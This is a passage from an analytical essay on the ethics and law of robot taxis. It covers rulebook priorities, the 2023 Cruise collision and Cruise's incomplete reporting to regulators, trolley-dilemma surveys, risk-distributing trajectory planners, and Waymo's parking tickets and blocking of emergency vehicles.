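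A rulebook represents the four kinds of rule-breaking differently. A manoeuvre covered by a lawful exception gets a violation score of zero on the rule it would otherwise break. In a case of necessity, a higher-ranked rule outweighs a lower one. To allow a tolerated violation, a designer has to rank the traffic rule below convenience, which at least makes the decision visible to a regulator.

If every rule has its own place in a single ranking, the rulebook produces a lexicographic order, in which a lower rule counts only among outcomes that tie on every higher one. This can give absurd results. Suppose the rule against crossing the line ranks first, clearance second and blockage last, with blockage scored in minutes. The taxi will then wait an hour behind a broken-down van on an empty road rather than put a tyre one centimetre over the line. Even if it can pass without crossing the line,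 it will still wait if that leaves 99 centimetres of clearance instead of the required metre, because no number of minutes can outweigh the missing centimetre.

The principles of D'Amato and colleagues contain a similar jump. The taxi may not swerve to save a pedestrian if doing so would leave an oncoming driver even one centimetre less room than the duty of care requires.

Ignoring small breaches only moves the problem to the edge of the tolerance. With a tolerance of ten centimetres, the taxi would pass if it was ten centimetres too close and wait an hour if it was eleven. Censi and colleagues also allow a designer to combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, so that one centimetre of clearance might be worth ten seconds of waiting. This removes the abrupt change, but somebody has to choose the weights. If human safety were part of the sum, enough waiting could justify an injury.

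Giving a whole category a fixed number avoids neither difficulty. In *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher propose a separate ethical program that assigns 10 to the safety of road users, 10 to the safety of passengers and 9 to obeying traffic rules. If a pedestrian hurries across in front of a car with a green light, the program recommends braking, because the safety of road users scores higher than obeying the rules. If another car is close behind, braking and driving on tie at 10, and the program hands control to a human driver, whom a robot taxi does not have. The example also treats braking at a green light as disobedience, although a green light only permits a driver to go.

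A few strict priority levels, with trade-offs inside each, seem best. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in nuTonomy's production software. They estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They would fix only one priority, human safety, at the top. They think regulators should set the other priorities on safety and liability after a public debate, because engineers should not have to.

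### Duties that begin with a breach

A violation score measures how bad a breach is, but it leaves out the new duties a driver often acquires by breaking a rule. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations. Even a justified breach can create one. In 1910, for example, the Supreme Court of Minnesota held that a shipowner was right to keep his ship tied to somebody else's dock during a storm, but had to pay for the damage to the dock.

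In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that simple deontic logic handles such duties badly. His puzzle, restated for a taxi, has four sentences. Let b mean "the taxi blocks the pedestrian crossing", let h mean "its hazard lights are on", and let → be the ordinary "if ... then" of classical logic.

1. The taxi ought not to block the crossing: O(not-b)
2. It ought to be that, if the taxi does not block the crossing, its hazard lights are off: O(not-b → not-h)
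3. If the taxi blocks the crossing, it ought to have its hazard lights on: b → O(h)
4. The taxi is blocking the crossing: b

All four sentences could easily be true on an ordinary afternoon. But the logic treats whatever follows from obligations as obligatory, so sentences 1 and 2 yield O(not-h), and sentences 3 and 4 yield O(h). The taxi must then have its lights both on and off, which the logic excludes as a contradiction.

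Moving the O does not help. If sentence 3 becomes O(b → h), it already follows from sentence 1, because a classical "if ... then" is true whenever its first part is false. But O(b → not-h) also follows, as does a duty to sound the horn all day if the taxi blocks the crossing. If sentence 2 becomes not-b → O(not-h), it follows from sentence 4 and adds nothing.

A common repair uses conditional obligations. O(h | b) means that h holds in the best outcomes where b holds. The best outcome overall is a clear crossing with the lights off, but if the crossing is blocked, the best outcomes have the lights on. O(not-b), O(not-h | not-b) and O(h | b) are then all true without contradiction. In 2006, Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo proposed another repair, a chain of duties in which breaching one brings the next into force.

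The conditional form has to be applied carefully, because a taxi that can still drive off the crossing should do so and not just switch on its lights. Staying there with its lights on is the best available outcome only when traffic has boxed it in. The car therefore has to keep track of what has happened and what it can still change. A rulebook suits this because it ranks bad outcomes as well as good ones. Censi and colleagues deliberately include no category of infeasible outcomes, so when every option is bad the car still has to pick the least bad one.

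### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a robot taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and the Nissan's driver fled. The taxi, which had no passengers, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath.

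Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and the engineering consultancy Exponent to do a technical analysis, and published both reports (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) is an independent and more critical reading of the two reports, though Koopman had to rely on their data.

The taxi may have broken a rule before anyone was hurt. While the woman was crossing its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's rule that drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must take due care and slow down or do whatever else is necessary for the pedestrian's safety.

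Exponent concluded that the taxi might have been unable to avoid hitting her, and thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But Koopman cites Exponent's own finding that braking as soon as she entered the taxi's lane would have prevented the impact. She was then 21.5 feet ahead, and the taxi was doing 18.4 miles per hour. Even with a delay of 0.2 seconds, it could have stopped in that distance by braking at about 6.9 metres per second squared, which is hard braking but possible on a dry road.

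What the taxi did next is harder to excuse. Cruise had programmed it with duties for the time after a collision. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, the software was designed to detect a collision and choose a response, in many cases pulling over out of traffic and in others staying where it was. Exponent's account shows how it chose wrongly:

1. The car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidars just before the impact. They detected only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, and the software concluded that she was beside the car.
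2. It therefore recorded a side impact, which called for a stop at the edge of the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.
3. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software looked for a better place to stop.
4. It moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped again only because one wheel was turning differently from the others. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

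The rule was at fault here, as well as, it seems, the taxi's perception. The software had lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this made no difference to its response, because after a collision the software treated any object other than a vehicle as a person. The taxi drove on under a rule that allowed it to move after hitting a presumed person if the person seemed to be at its side. In conditional form, Cruise's rule was something like O(pull over | side impact), but there had been no side impact.

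A safer rule would keep the car still after it hits what may be a person, until somebody has established where that person is. Moving too soon can maim someone, while waiting needlessly blocks a lane for a few minutes. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote assistance. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already moving by then. He suggests that criticism of robot taxis stranded in traffic may have encouraged Cruise's designers to get the car out of the way quickly. If so, they put keeping the lane clear ahead of preventing an injury that the car could not rule out.

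The Stanford and Ford principles, published a year earlier, contain part of the remedy. If the car's perception fails when a collision is imminent, they require it to assume that the hazard is still there, even if it no longer knows where. But they also count a "minimal risk condition" as a safe end to an emergency manoeuvre, and Cruise's taxi was pulling over to reach one. As Koopman notes, the term means only a stable stop and does not guarantee minimal risk.

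Exponent wrote that an attentive human would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. NHTSA said that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

Other duties fell to people. The Vienna Convention requires drivers in an accident to stop and, if anyone is hurt, to notify the police. The UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2021) describes a survey about a girl hit by an empty self-driving car with no witnesses. Respondents felt strongly that the car should stop, call the police and record the scene. In San Francisco, a bystander called the emergency services about two minutes after the collision. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its remote staff ever did.

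The company also owed regulators an accurate account. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October, but its reports to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash both left it out. Quinn Emanuel found that staff had meant to show officials the full video and rely on it to disclose what happened, but that poor internet connections had interfered. It also found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. However, the firm had interviewed no regulators, and its conclusion looks weaker now that Cruise has admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation (Justice Department, 2024). The penalty was a criminal fine of $500,000, under a three-year agreement that deferred prosecution (Claims Journal, 2024).

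California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Quinn Emanuel called the order a self-inflicted wound, and Koopman thinks Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason it had to stop operating.

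## Distributing risk and choosing between harms

On a narrow two-lane road, a robot taxi catches up with a cyclist while a car approaches from the other direction. If the taxi overtakes within its lane, it passes close to the cyclist. If it swings out, the cyclist gets more room, but the oncoming driver and the taxi's passenger face a greater chance of a head-on collision. The taxi can also wait behind the cyclist, which delays the passenger.

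When a robot taxi passes a cyclist, almost certainly nobody will get hurt, however much room it leaves. But a large fleet passes cyclists many thousands of times a week, so the room its software leaves them affects how many it injures in a year. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a summary from IEAI, an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, makes the same point about braking and following distance.

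Public debate has mostly concerned a different situation, in which a crash is unavoidable and the car can only choose whom to hit. Philosophers call such cases trolley problems, after Philippa Foot's example of a runaway tram that will kill five people unless its driver steers it onto a track where it will kill one. Foot's driver chooses once between two certain outcomes. The taxi behind the cyclist can vary its speed and its gap, each possible collision is very unlikely, and the fleet repeats the choice every day. A principle such as "save the greater number" may settle Foot's case, but it is not enough to determine how much room the taxi should leave.

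### What people want from other people's cars

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, average approval of the sacrifice was 23% when it would save only one pedestrian.

The answers changed when people considered buying such a car. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with somebody they knew, usually a relative, and rated how likely they were to buy each type on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. In the last survey, the median was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social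 dilemma, because people want everybody else to ride in self-sacrificing cars. They warn that a law requiring such cars could delay the switch to safer vehicles and so cause more deaths than it prevented.

These were opinions about cars that nobody could yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that those opinions might change. The finding also applies less directly to robot taxis, because their passengers buy a ride rather than a car. Any incentive to favour the passenger therefore lies mainly with the operator, which competes for riders.

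The same three researchers then helped build the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. Visitors saw a car with failed brakes and decided whether it should stay on course or swerve, knowing exactly who would die in each case. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied in nine factors, including the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

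Respondents most strongly preferred sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. Respondents only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers. Awad and colleagues found three clusters among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster, mainly Latin America and places with French influence, had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

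Germany had meanwhile asked a commission instead of the public. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives of Daimler and Volkswagen. Their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules, four of which concern unavoidable crashes:

- Rule 5 requires a design that keeps dilemmas from arising, including defensive driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.
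- Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property.
- Rule 8 says that nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and forbids offsetting victims against one another. It adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and that people who help to create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who do not.

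Two parts of Rule 9 seem to conflict, because reducing the number of injuries looks like offsetting victims against one another. One way to reconcile them is to ask when the choice is made. A policy of braking earlier near schools reduces everybody's risk before anyone knows who will be in danger, whereas steering into one identifiable person to save two others offsets that person's life against theirs.

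The ban on considering age also contradicts one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues expect a backlash when a car sacrifices children, but they do not conclude that Germany should change its rule. Germany has since written the ban into its 2021 law on autonomous driving.

### Should dilemmas guide the design?

The fullest recent defence of trolley cases comes from Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. Combined with the two studies, it gives an argument like this:

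1. However safe robot taxis become, some will face situations in which every manoeuvre harms somebody.
2. The software will do something in those situations, and even plain braking determines who gets hurt.
3. Unlike a startled human driver, its makers can decide beforehand and take their time.
4. A deliberate decision about who gets hurt is a moral one, so it needs a principle that the public can accept.
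5. Simplified dilemmas show which principles are right, or at least which ones people accept.
6. Designers and regulators should therefore settle such dilemmas and build the answers into the car.

Critics of the first premise say such situations are too rare to matter. Prakken reports that they hardly ever occur in Dutch case law. Awad and colleagues reply that drivers who die in crashes cannot report a dilemma and that survivors may not have noticed one. They add that a car needs a rule for these cases however rare they are. This supports having some rule, but a simple one might be enough, and a rule the car almost never uses will save few lives. Robot taxis log what happens before a crash, so operators could now count the dilemmas.

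The objection to the fifth premise is that the dilemmas assume knowledge no car has. Hölzer (2025), a doctoral researcher who also works on driving ethics for Mercedes-Benz, reviews Paulo and Kirchmair's book at length in *Enter Technico* and points out that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. Awad and colleagues concede that it was unrealistic to treat outcomes as certain, but say they needed to do so to keep the study manageable.

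Paulo and Kirchmair defend the simplification by comparing a thought experiment to a laboratory, because it isolates one moral question from everything else. This is reasonable in philosophy, since cases that differ in many other ways can't show whether the number of people harmed matters. But a regulator has to consider the other factors too. A car may have to compare a 5% chance of killing one person with a 40% chance of breaking another's leg, and an answer to Foot's case does not determine which is worse. As Hölzer notes, Paulo and Kirchmair themselves tell regulators that probabilities matter.

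Even a reliable survey shows only people's preferences, which might be unjust. Their answers also depend on how the question is asked. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray repeated some of the dilemmas with fewer than 1,000 people and added an option to treat both sides equally. The share who would save the person of higher status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% wanted the car to ignore age.

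Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of participants still wanted to save as many people as possible and 17.9% chose equal treatment, but Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and found the two figures reversed. If Hölzer is right, the preference for saving more lives, which the book presents as perhaps its most important finding, has much less support than reported.

In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, Paulo and Möck defend such surveys by arguing that the data can inform regulation without dictating it. Paulo and Kirchmair propose judging a policy by its support from public preferences and established moral theories, with human rights breaking any tie. For example, the public is divided on whether a car should consider age. A utilitarian, who wants the most well-being overall, might favour the young, while a follower of Kant would reject the distinction. The right to equality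 breaks the tie, so the car should ignore age. This answer is sensible, but the German commission had reached it without a survey.

Prakken objects that Dutch courts mostly ask how much care the driver should have taken to avoid the danger, and seldom ask whom the driver should have hit. Prakken therefore wants researchers to work on careful, anticipatory driving before they work on moral algorithms. Santoni de Sio similarly complains that thought experiments about tragic choices give engineers no method, and recommends designing the whole transport system so that fewer such choices arise.

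The objection changes the priorities, although defenders of dilemmas can accept it and still insist that some crashes will remain. Slowing down makes a street safer for everyone, whereas resolving a dilemma can only move the harm to somebody else. After the collision in Santa Monica, for example, the dispute was about the taxi's speed, and nobody needed a theory about whose life was worth more.

For the cases that remain, Hölzer proposes braking as the default. Swerving brings in new uncertainties, such as the road surface, a rollover or a cyclist whom the sensors have missed. UN Regulation 157, the rules for automated lane keeping, allows a car to swerve only under three conditions:

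- Swerving must be at least as safe as braking for the people in the car and for other road users.
- It must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
- It must not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably hard.

Together these conditions rule out most of the swerves in the Moral Machine. The car may not steer into one person to save five, or sacrifice its passenger by steering into a wall. Braking is still a choice, as the second premise says, because it leaves the danger with whoever is in front. Hölzer argues that those people will often have caused the danger by breaking a traffic rule. This justification is weak when the person in front is a child. A stronger one is that braking usually reduces the harm to the person in danger without endangering anyone else.

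### Risk as probability times harm

A planner can treat unavoidable crashes as extreme cases of the ordinary sharing of risk. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023, built such a planner. At each step it generates many possible paths. For each path it estimates every road user's risk as

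R = p × H,

where p is the probability of a collision and H the harm it would do to that road user, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst. A neural network predicts where the others will go, and p comes from the uncertainty of its predictions. Because the risk changes along the path, the planner uses the highest value.

The estimate of harm starts from how abruptly a crash would change each party's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, this is

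Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. If a taxi of two tonnes and a car of one tonne collide head-on at 50 kilometres per hour each, the taxi's speed changes by 33 kilometres per hour and the car's by 67. A curve fitted to American crash data converts the change of speed and the point of impact into H, with a separate curve for pedestrians and cyclists. The estimate ignores damage to property and, in line with the German rules, the victims' personal features.

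The planner then discards every path whose risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level, unless no other path is left. For each remaining path it adds costs for comfort and travel time to a cost for risk:

J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

Each w is a weight, and the four terms stand for ethical principles:

- J_B, total risk, is the average of everybody's risk.
- J_E, equality, is the average difference in risk between any two road users.
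- J_M, concern for the worst off, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- J_R, responsibility, is the sum of each person's risk multiplied by a number r, from 0 to just below 1, for how far that person is responsible for the danger. Subtracting it makes the risk of responsible people count for less.

### Two ways past a cyclist

Suppose the taxi can pass the cyclist closely or swing wide. To keep the numbers simple, let every collision have a harm of 0.5. On the close path, the taxi hits the cyclist in 20 of every million passes and the oncoming car in two. On the wide path, it hits the cyclist in eight and the car in 14. Each path thus leads to 22 collisions, but a collision with the car endangers two people, the passenger and the other driver. Multiplying by 0.5 gives these risks per million passes:

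| | Pass close | Swing wide |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 10 | 4 |
| Taxi passenger | 1 | 7 |
| Oncoming driver | 1 | 7 |
| Average risk (J_B) | 4 | 6 |
| Average difference (J_E) | 6 | 2 |

Passing close has the lower total risk, 12 against 18, but the cyclist bears most of it. The taxi chooses the path with the lower score, which combines total risk and inequality. If the two have equal weight, the close path scores 4 + 6 = 10 and the wide path 6 + 2 = 8, so the taxi swings wide. If total risk has three times the weight of inequality, the scores are 18 and 20, and the taxi passes close. The paths tie when total risk has twice the weight.

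A limit on acceptable risk can determine what the taxi does before it applies the weights. If nobody may bear a risk above 8 per million, only the wide path is allowed. If the limit is 5 per million, neither path is allowed and the taxi waits behind the cyclist, as a careful driver probably would on such a road.

Giving weight to equality can also have odd results. Suppose one path gives three people risks of 4, 3 and 3, and another gives each of them a risk of 4. The second path is worse for two people and better for nobody, but the planner chooses it if equality has even slightly more weight than total risk. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and it is a good reason to give equality less weight than total risk.

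Concern for the worst off does not affect the choice between the close and wide paths, because the greatest possible harm is 0.5 on both. If swinging wide raised it to 0.6, J_M would rise by 0.1 with γ = 1, which is 50,000 times the two-in-a-million difference that decided the choice at equal weights. With γ = 30, the increase would be about 0.2 in a million and would hardly matter. Equal weights therefore do not give the principles equal influence, because the exponent γ acts as a hidden weight.

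Responsibility can also change the result. With a weight of 1.5 on total risk and 1 on equality, the close path has a cost of 12 and the wide path 11, so the taxi passes wide. If the cyclist has no lights, the planner sets r at 0.5, and J_R is an average like J_B, the costs fall to 9.5 and 10. The taxi then passes close, which raises the cyclist's risk from 4 to 10 because of the missing lights. Dutch courts take nearly the opposite view, since they expect motorists to allow for cyclists without lights.

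The published formula for J_R, however, is a sum, so with three road users and any r above one third, greater danger to the cyclist would lower the path's cost for total risk. Geisslinger and colleagues say that their planner never seeks to increase a responsible person's risk without benefit, so they probably meant an average.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios from American, European and Chinese roads. The ethical planner gave its principles equal weights and left out responsibility, because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

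Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the risks to other road users were clearly lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. The car's own risk was similar with both planners, though slightly higher with the ethical one. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than people in vehicles, because a crash hurts them more.

This result is weaker than it seems because it uses the same risk estimates that the ethical planner was built to reduce. The harm from crashes that happened in the simulations is a more independent test. By that measure, the ethical and selfish planners did about equally well for other road users as a whole, though there were few crashes to compare.

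Kirchmair and Paulo were also early critics of this planner, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). According to a 2026 summary of their comment, they objected that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. Total risk and equality do conflict in the cyclist case. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the choice of weights to a social consensus and plan to ask people which ones they prefer, so the objection that preferences are not justifications applies to their approach too.

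The 2026 summary comes from *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), which also argues that earlier planners treat risk as the same from both sides, although two road users may differ in how badly a crash would hurt them and in how well each can predict the other. The point about injury is too hard on Geisslinger and colleagues, whose formula already gives the lighter vehicle the larger change of speed. The point about prediction is new. For example, when a taxi overtakes a slower car through that car's blind spot, the taxi can predict the other driver well, but the other driver may not know that the taxi is there.

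Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that can minimise the car's own risk, the other road users' risk, or the average of the two. They ran 683 scenarios, most of them at T-junctions, and varied how uncertain the other road users were about the car. Minimising the average, rather than only the car's own risk, raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only the others' risk gave the highest total risk, because it put so much risk on the car.

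The shared setting also changed how the car merged. When the other drivers could predict it well, it accelerated into a narrow gap. When they could not, it slowed down and took a larger gap further back. This refinement is useful because it makes the taxi treat being hard to predict as a drawback. However, the simulated vehicles did not react to the car, and the researchers set the drivers' uncertainty by hand. A real taxi would have to estimate that uncertainty, and Tolksdorf and colleagues say that models for doing so are at an early stage.

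Estimates of risk can also be unequal without anyone intending it. Hölzer notes that sensors have more trouble detecting small bodies, so children may be at greater risk even if the code doesn't use age. Banning personal features from the formula does not prevent this. Developers have to measure how well the car detects children, which requires labelling children in their test data.

### May a hired driver favour its passenger?

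A selfish planner would pass the cyclist closely, because the passenger's risk is 1 on that path and 7 if the taxi swings wide. A planner could also favour the passenger more moderately, by counting the passenger's risk somewhat more than other people's. If total risk and equality have equal weight, the taxi passes close only if the passenger's risk counts for more than twice anyone else's.

Some favouritism towards the passenger is defensible. The passenger has paid for a safe ride, and California requires anyone who carries people for reward to use the utmost care for their safety. Lawyers and doctors put their clients and patients first, and most people think they should. The surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues add a practical reason, since people who fear that a car might sacrifice them may stay with more dangerous human drivers.

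A Dutch case seems to support the passenger too. A driver at night swerved into the left lane to avoid a roe deer that had run onto the road, and hit another car. According to Prakken, the Supreme Court held that the driver could not be expected to choose a real risk of serious injury to himself.

That reasoning does not transfer well to a robot taxi. The court made allowance for a frightened person who had a moment to save himself. The software has no life to protect, and the company chooses the software's weights months in advance. The German commission draws a similar distinction in Rule 8. It says that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully but may not be culpable, and that such judgments, made after the event, cannot readily be turned into instructions for a program.

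Rule 9 goes further against the passenger by forbidding those who create the risks of a trip to sacrifice people who are not involved. Somebody who orders a taxi helps to create that risk and benefits from the trip, whereas a pedestrian on the pavement does neither, so the taxi would not be allowed to mount the pavement to save its passenger. The rule gives less guidance about an oncoming driver, who also creates risk by bringing a car onto the road. Dutch liability law, like Rule 9, favours those outside the car, since it strictly protects pedestrians and cyclists. The passenger is also protected by a seat belt, airbags and the car's steel body, so equal concern for everyone will often mean giving more room to the cyclist.

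The comparison with lawyers and doctors also has limits, because professional loyalty permits extra effort for a client but seldom permits harming outsiders. A lawyer may argue only for the client but may not bribe a witness, and a doctor may not take a kidney from one patient to save another. People already use robot taxis in large numbers, apparently without asking whom the car would save, which is some evidence against the fear of losing riders.

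The better view is that a robot taxi may favour its passenger only where this does not increase the risk to others. It can refuse to set off until the passenger is wearing a seat belt, and if two paths are equally safe for everyone outside, it can take the one that is safer for the passenger. When it is beside the cyclist, it should give the passenger's risk the same weight as anyone else's.

This would be hard to enforce from the outside. The close path is best for the passenger, but it also has the lowest total risk, so an operator could defend it without mentioning the passenger. A regulator who saw only the taxi's path could not tell which of these reasons determined the choice, and would have to inspect the weights.

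## The duties of a taxi driver to passengers, company and city

A robot taxi has duties to its passenger that it owes to nobody else on the street, although it should not put the passenger's safety above a cyclist's. A taxi driver has to accept passengers without discriminating, help those who need help, let them out somewhere safe and look after them if they fall ill on the way. The driver also has duties to the company, which wants its cars to be busy, and to the city, which has to keep its streets open for buses and ambulances.

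### What a taxi owes besides driving

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act entitles everyone to full and equal service from a business, whatever their race, sex, religion or disability. Human drivers have not always followed such rules. Yanbo Ge and colleagues found in an experiment published in 2016 that Uber drivers in Boston cancelled more than twice as often on passengers with African American-sounding names. Software that ignores names cannot discriminate by name, and there seems to be no documented case of a robot taxi rejecting somebody for such a reason. But the company decides where the service runs, and it can exclude a poor district without any car refusing a passenger.

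Federal rules under the Americans with Disabilities Act forbid taxi companies to refuse disabled people who can use their cars, to charge them more, or to refuse to help stow a wheelchair. A robot taxi can easily meet the first two requirements, and it has no driver who might object to a guide dog, but it also has no driver to stow a wheelchair. Passengers who cannot leave their wheelchairs also need a ramp and somebody to secure the chair, so Waymo has sent them accessible vans with human drivers. Waymo's cars can also get in the way of other disabled people. In Austin, one drew a $519 fine for parking in a space reserved for disabled drivers, according to Digital Trends' *Waymo's driverless cars keep getting parking tickets in Austin*.

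American courts generally expect a company that carries passengers to protect them from foreseeable attacks and to give first aid when it knows they are ill. In December 2025, a woman gave birth in a Waymo on her way to a San Francisco hospital. The company's staff noticed unusual activity in the car, spoke to her and called the emergency services, but the taxi reached the hospital before help arrived. Most human drivers could have done little more. But a passenger whose heart stops needs someone to start chest compressions at once, which a remote worker cannot do.

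Harassment is harder to deal with. In September 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and asked the woman inside for her phone number. The car stayed where it was, as it should when people are in its way, so she could not leave. Anyone on foot can trap the passenger of a car that never moves while somebody is in front of it. A human driver might have reversed, sounded the horn or talked to the men.

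A company can notice such emergencies only by monitoring the cabin, which affects the passenger's privacy. A robot taxi can record everything passengers say and do, most of which a human driver would forget. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people find out what personal information a large company holds about them and, with exceptions, have it deleted. In April 2025, the Los Angeles police published a Waymo's video of a hit-and-run. That video showed a public street, but the police could also ask for a recording of the back seat.

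California law requires drivers to pull over and stop for an approaching emergency vehicle. During San Francisco's power failure of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped, but many then stayed in the way. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), submitted to state regulators also on behalf of the city's police and fire departments, describes the results. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire, although the city had sent robotaxi companies two messages to avoid the area. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold.

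Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area that day, and they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of cases the car drove on without anyone having to fetch it. SFMTA concedes that its records are incomplete and cannot always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power failure. It also could not find out how long each stop lasted, because Waymo claimed the details were confidential.

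Since July 2026, California's emergency officials have been able to order a fleet to leave or avoid an area, and the manufacturer has two minutes to pass the order on to its cars. Such an order would not free a car that cannot move until a remote worker responds to it. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours (KQED, 2026). The mayor then wrote to the state, saying that regulating for typical conditions was no longer enough.

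### 8,309 parking tickets

Courts have long held that a carrier's duty of care includes letting passengers off at a safe place. In a crowded city, this duty often conflicts with the parking rules. San Francisco issued Waymo 4,178 parking tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, a total of 8,309, according to city data obtained for Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines up to 17 July came to $957,008, or about $115 per ticket. Unlike a ticket for a moving violation, a parking ticket never needed a human driver, because the car's registered owner has to pay it.

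Fleet growth can explain only part of the ticket total that Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) attributes to it. In 2024 Waymo received 589 tickets, and Gizmodo's *San Francisco Hit Waymo With Hundreds of Traffic Citations in 2024* put its fleet in the city at 300 cars, so each car got about two tickets on average. By mid-2026, Waymo had about 1,200 cars in the whole Bay Area and was getting about six tickets per car per year. Each car may have been making more trips by then, and the city may have been checking more often.

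The most common violation, with 2,038 tickets, was parking in stands reserved for buses and other specific vehicles. Three places account for 1,234 tickets, or 15% of the total, including 577 at a single address near Fisherman's Wharf. A human driver who kept getting tickets at the same kerb would probably stop somewhere else. Waymo could presumably make its whole fleet avoid that kerb by changing its map.

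Waymo says that it pays its tickets "like any other driver" and is working with the city to reduce them. According to The Washington Times (2025), Waymo's cars typically stop in a restricted zone when the only alternative is a busy road or a place far from the customer's destination. Gizmodo reports that Waymo has also said its cars can get tickets while waiting. The first reason is much better than the second, because a taxi that lets somebody out in a loading zone may be sparing them a dangerous walk, while an empty taxi that waits there only saves the company a drive to a legal space. The published figures do not show how many of the ticketed cars had a passenger.

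A taxi that stops for a passenger may get in other people's way. In June 2026, a Waymo stood in a green bicycle lane near San Francisco's baseball stadium with its lights flashing, and a cyclist and somebody on an electric scooter had to go round it. World Journal's *自駕計程車Waymo頻頻停靠自行車道 舊金山將開罰* notes that California generally forbids cars to stop in bicycle lanes. The exceptions it lists, such as rubbish collection and emergencies, do not include taxis. Some observers defended the car, saying that human drivers do the same. Waymo called picking up and dropping off passengers a complex challenge and said it supported more loading zones and better protection for bicycle lanes.

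The fines give the company little reason to change. At roughly one ticket every two months, they cost about two dollars per car per day, and Koopman told Electrek that the price of a ticket "is nothing to Waymo". A fine therefore works more like a fee for using the kerb. There is also no driver in the car to see the ticket and learn from it. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a Waymo that drove around the city with a parking ticket still stuck to its windscreen.

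Austin has issued far fewer tickets, but the fleet repeats its mistakes there too. Of 83 citations since 2024, 64 were for tow-away zones. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by InsideEVs said the company reviews every citation and may contest those it considers mistaken.

### Settling conflicts by argument

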